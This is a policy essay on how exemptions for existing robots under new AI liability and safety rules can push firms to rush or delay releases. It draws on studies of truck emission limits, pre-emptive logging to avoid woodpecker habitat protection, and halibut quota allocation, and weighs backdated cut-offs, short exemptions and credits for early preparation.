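Uncertainty can also make firms delay a release. Suppose a finished robot would earn its owner 1,000 a year, and there is a 50% chance that regulators will decide in six months to require the secure log recorder, which costs 100 in a new robot and 1,500 in an old one. If the firm releases the robot now, it expects to spend 750 on the recorder. If it waits, it expects to spend 50 but loses 500 of earnings. Waiting is cheaper by 200, so customers go without a useful robot for half a year.

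Firms are more likely to wait when they would have to commit money they can't get back. Uncertainty about liability is a weaker reason to wait, because a firm can switch a robot back to approver level or withdraw it if the final rule turns out to be harsh.

Exempting existing robots from the recorder removes this reason to delay, and it doesn't cause a rush if strict liability applies to every robot. Releasing a robot just before the cut-off date saves the developer 100 on the recorder, but skipping the tests costs it 6,000 in payments to victims. Exempting existing robots from liability, however, is dangerous. Shavell (2008) opposes even a partial exemption that would limit damages to the harm people expected when the firm acted.

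### Trucks bought before the limits changed

The best measurements of stockpiling come from American trucking. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised much stricter exhaust limits for heavy trucks, starting with the 2007 models. The limits covered only new trucks, so a haulier could avoid the cost of the new equipment by buying a few months sooner. Newspapers discussed this tactic, and some analysts recommended it.

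*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) compares monthly American sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015 with sales predicted from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season. In each of the seven months before the limits took effect, hauliers bought about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks than predicted, or roughly 30% of an average month's sales. In each of the seven months after, they bought about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer than predicted. The increase and decrease roughly cancel out, so hauliers seem to have bought trucks earlier without buying more overall.

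They avoided a modest cost. The EPA expected the limits to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. The robot in an earlier example cost 3,000, and a four-year exemption from strict liability would be worth 11,200 on it, so the incentive to stockpile robots could be far stronger.

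The effect on pollution is unclear. The trucks that hauliers bought early were dirtier than those they would have bought later. But in Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the extra trucks push down freight rates, which makes the oldest and dirtiest trucks unprofitable, so owners scrap them sooner. Robots rushed into use could do some good in the same way if they replaced older and more dangerous machines.

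The study has no comparison group, because Canada adopted the same limits at the same time and Mexico followed soon after. Its estimates therefore depend on how well the model separates the effects of the limits from those of the oil price and the economy, which were both changing quickly. ERM, a group that supported strict limits, said there was no evidence that hauliers buy early, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys*. But Heavy Duty Trucking has also reported that some fleets were already buying early, to some extent, ahead of new limits in 2027.

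### Forests cut before the woodpeckers came

Landowners can also escape a rule by removing whatever would bring them under it. The American Endangered Species Act forbids damaging a protected species' habitat, but only on land where the species lives. In the 1990s, making room for a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines, could cost a forest owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Owners could legally avoid this loss by cutting the pines before any woodpeckers arrived.

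Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, followed 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990, and owners harvested 385 of them. A stand of 50-year-old trees had a 44.1% chance of being cut with no woodpeckers nearby and a 50.9% chance with 171 colonies within 15 miles, the average for the region where the birds were most common. Owners in such areas also cut their trees at an age about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes, because the average harvest age would also fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70.

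The study compares places, so some other difference between areas with woodpeckers and the rest of the state could explain part of the gap. The estimates account for tree age and type, land quality and kind of owner. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, though that may be because owners who already had woodpeckers weren't allowed to cut.

Similarly, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that habitat protection brought land development forward by about a year.

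The effect can fade. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. This may be because the rules had become milder by then. In 1992 a draft government manual halved the area of old pine that owners had to keep for each colony, and a 1995 programme promised owners that more woodpeckers would not bring more restrictions.

Legislators regulating AI could cause the same kind of reaction by protecting a safeguard only where it already exists. Suppose they announce in January that, starting in July, developers may not remove consent requests from any robot that has them. A developer that might want to remove them in a few years would then have a reason to do it before July. A law requiring robots to request consent at dangerous junctions, whether or not they did so before, would not create that incentive.

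### Doctors who moved before the law did

The study closest to liability, *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015), examines the limits on punitive damages that 19 American states adopted between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. These limits made it less costly for doctors to be sued. The study compares the number of doctors in high-risk specialties in these states with the number elsewhere, from five years before each limit to four years after it.

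Doctors had good reasons to act before the law changed. Moving a practice is expensive, so a new doctor choosing a state cares what its liability law will be for decades. Doctors could also see the change coming, because two of Pennsylvania's big newspapers published 84 articles that mentioned tort reform in the four years before the state limited punitive damages in January 1997.

Malani and Reif estimated that the limits raised the number of doctors by 1.1% when they ignored anticipation, and by 1.5% to 2.6% when they allowed for it, with an increase of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before the law changed. The first estimate is lower because the standard method counts doctors who came early in the pre-reform baseline.

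This evidence is weaker than the evidence on trucks. Malani and Reif acknowledge that they cannot cleanly test whether doctors came because they expected the limits or states adopted the limits for reasons connected to the number of doctors. They argue for the first explanation because the limits applied to all industries and followed scandals unrelated to medicine. The differences between their estimates are not statistically significant, and the early effect is not significant in some of their models. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) studied nine states that later capped damages for pain and suffering, and found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose. Those caps were a different kind of limit from a different decade, but the result suggests that liability may have little or no effect on where doctors work.

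Early reactions also distort evaluations of a new rule. Suppose firms that expect strict liability start fitting sensors, and harm per robot falls from 3,500 to 3,300 the year before the rule begins and to 3,000 the year after. Comparing those two years credits the rule with a reduction of 300 instead of 500. A rush to buy before a rule begins makes its effect look too large. Truck sales were about 9,000 a month lower just after the 2007 limits than just before, but most of that difference came from buyers changing when they bought. Legislators who plan to review a rule should therefore collect data from before the announcement.

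### Whether AI developers do the same

None of this evidence concerns AI developers, so it doesn't show whether they have timed releases around the EU's dates. Researchers could look for this around 9 December 2026, because the EU's new product liability rules cover only products sold after that date. They could compare sales of robots and connected devices before and after it with sales in earlier years and in countries outside the EU, since Christmas raises December sales anyway. If developers released products early, their records would show tests that ended sooner than planned. A regulator could ask for those records when it investigates an accident, and a court could treat unexplained cuts to testing as evidence of carelessness.

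### Backdating the cut-off

Legislators can prevent most of a rush to release robots early by exempting only those already in use on the day of the announcement. A developer that releases an untested robot after that day pays 20,000 over four years instead of the 14,000 it would pay with an exemption, so it finishes its tests. This cutoff also lets legislators give older robots a longer exemption without encouraging early releases.

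*Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash, 2009) describes how American fishery managers used this method. To protect fish stocks, they divided the yearly halibut and sablefish catch into quotas, which went only to owners and lessees of boats that had landed these fish between 1988 and 1990. The size of each quota depended on the boat's best catches between 1984 and 1990. The rule took effect years later, but later catches did not count. The managers explained that counting them would have led more people to start fishing and those already fishing to fish harder to earn bigger quotas. A federal appeals court found this reasoning persuasive.

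Backdating only works if everyone knows which day counts as the announcement. A minister's speech, a leaked draft and a published bill could each qualify. Nash cites a suggestion by the law professor Kyle Logue that new tax laws should apply from the date when someone first proposes them in Congress. For AI, this could produce a dozen competing dates, most of them from bills that never pass. It is simpler to write the cut-off into the first official text and keep that date if the text changes, unless the change brings in systems that the first text left out.

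### Why repeated backdating becomes predictable

The first backdated cut-off takes firms by surprise. After several more, they learn that any exemption will cover only systems in use before the announcement, so they try to release theirs before it. They often have enough warning. Nash cites the law professor David Dana's observation that many years can pass between the first serious proposal to protect natural land and the regulation itself.

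The same thing has happened in markets for pollution permits. Regulators usually give out permits in proportion to past emissions, so a firm that expects a market can earn more permits by polluting more now. The economist Corbett Grainger calls this a "race to allocations", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023). In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger model the race and find that firms produce too much before the market starts, which can leave pollution much worse than if nobody had expected regulation.

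Exempting a set number of robots, rather than particular ones, would give firms a reason to buy robots just to have them counted. If a firm could exempt as many robots as it had on the cut-off date, each exemption would be worth 11,200 over four years. The firm could buy a robot for 3,000, take it out briefly once a day until officials had counted it, and make 8,200. Exempting particular robots avoids this because an idle robot causes little harm, so its exemption saves the owner little.

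Nash proposes varying the terms within limits. One fishery might base quotas on catches from the three years before its quota scheme began, and another on catches from a five-year period that ended three years before its own. Nash compares this to a teacher who doesn't tell students which topics will be in the exam. The uncertainty should cover only who gets the exemption, because firms that couldn't predict the liability rule itself would have no reason to prepare for it.

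To deter a developer from rushing, uncertainty only has to make rushing unprofitable on average. Suppose a developer knows that strict liability is coming but doesn't know whether the exemption will cover its untested robot. With a four-year exemption, it gains 10,000 if the robot is covered and loses 6,000 if it isn't, so it rushes if it thinks the chance of coverage is above 37.5%. With a two-year exemption, it gains only 2,000 and the loss is the same, so the chance must be above 75%. Shortening the exemption therefore makes an uncertain cut-off more effective at deterring a rush.

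Robots are harder to deal with than fishing, however, because someone who fishes in the wrong years gets no quota, while a robot released early is covered by every later cut-off. Suppose officials draw the cut-off at random from the 12 months before the announcement. A developer that releases its robot six months before the announcement has a 50% chance of cover, so it rushes. If officials draw from the previous 24 months, the chance falls to 25%, and the developer waits. But a developer that sees the law coming 18 months ahead can raise its chance to 75% by releasing its robot then. Large firms with good lawyers and lobbyists are the most likely to see it coming.

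### What backdating costs in fairness and trust

*Rational Retroactivity in a Commercial Context* (Frisch, 2007) begins with a driver who parks on a street with no meter and comes back to find a new meter and a ticket. Frisch based the story on a real case in Richmond, Virginia, where the city had removed the meter during construction and decided not to enforce the ticket. Most people think fining the driver would be unfair because the driver couldn't have known.

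A backdated exemption is milder than retroactive liability, since strict liability would still cover only accidents that happen after the rule begins. It resembles a city charging every parked car from the moment it installs a meter, except cars that arrived before the previous day. Drivers might accept the charge but resent the exception. Frisch also notes that American courts have traditionally applied new interpretations of tort law to past conduct, so firms already face a harsher kind of surprise.

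Developers who narrowly miss the cutoff have a stronger complaint. Suppose two developers finish their tests on schedule, one a week before the announcement and the other a week after. With a four-year exemption, the first pays 2,800 per robot and the second pays 14,000 for the same amount of harm. The halibut scheme had similar results. A boat owner who fished for halibut until 1987 and again from 1991, but for something else in between, got nothing, while one who landed halibut only in 1989 got a share. The appeals court upheld the scheme but called it "a troubling case". A shorter exemption makes such accidents of timing matter less.

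Trust suffers most if legislators publish one cut-off date and later replace it with an earlier one. A developer that relied on the published date has a real grievance, and other firms will doubt the next published date, as they do after a postponement. Choosing the terms after the event also makes favouritism easier to hide. Nash warns that a legislature can appear to allocate rights fairly while rewarding its friends through the details. If officials use a random cut-off, they should announce the range of possible dates in advance and draw the date in public.

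A short exemption avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on surprise. A one-year exemption deters the rush in the first example whether firms have known about it for a week or a decade. Legislators should therefore rely mainly on short exemptions and use a backdated cut-off only where old systems need a longer exemption, such as robots that their developers can no longer reach.

### Tying the exemption to each robot

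An exemption can lead to much more harm if it covers a whole design rather than individual machines. Suppose a developer plans to sell 500 robots but can build only 50 before the cut-off date. If the exemption covers later copies of the same design, as it would have under the Commission's 2025 proposal for the EU AI Act, the developer needs to release only one robot early to exempt all 500. If each copy is exempt for four years, the developer gains 5 million and adds 3 million of harm. If the exemption covers only the robots already in use, the developer can rush at most 50, which cuts its gain to 500,000 and the added harm to 300,000.

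Exempting individual machines limits a rush before the cut-off but doesn't prevent it. The American exhaust limits exempted individual trucks, and hauliers still stocked up before the limits took effect. This approach works only if making another copy takes time and money, and a developer of software agents could issue 100,000 licences the night before the cut-off. For software, the exemption should cover only copies that customers were using for real work, for example in each of the three months before the announcement. The developer would have to prove this from its logs, which gives it a reason to keep them.

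### Rewarding firms that prepare early

An exemption can also discourage useful preparation. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of legal, economic and political research on the environment, finds that exempting existing users removes their incentive to cut pollution before a regulation arrives. A robot firm likewise has no financial incentive to add the extra sensor early, because it costs 300 a year and saves the firm only 100 a year until strict liability begins.

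A credit of a little over 200 per robot, perhaps as a discount on registration or audit fees, would persuade the firm to fit the sensor a year early, leaving society 200 better off for each sensor. But the credit would also go to firms that planned to fit the sensor anyway. If those firms account for half the credited sensors, the public gives up more than 400 in fees for each additional sensor, not far below the 500 of harm it prevents. Some firms might also delay buying a sensor until the scheme opened. Counting sensors fitted before the announcement would prevent this delay but cost still more.

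Legislators should not pay the credit as a discount on later liability, because a firm that pays for less than 60% of the harm has no reason to keep the sensor.

A promise about future rules can achieve some of the same effect for less money. Nash, writing with Richard Revesz, argues that firms may put off expensive improvements if a stricter rule could soon make them obsolete. The American woodpecker programme addresses this fear. Surveyors count the birds already on an owner's land, and the owner agrees to keep enough habitat for that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may cut the trees those birds use after giving officials 60 days' notice, according to News From The States.

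Under a similar promise for robots, a recorder fitted before the rule starts would satisfy the rule for four years, even if the final specification is different. Regulators would have to accept some recorders that fall slightly short of the final standard, so they should publish a minimum that early recorders must meet. Because the promise involves no payment, no firm gains by delaying a recorder it was about to fit.
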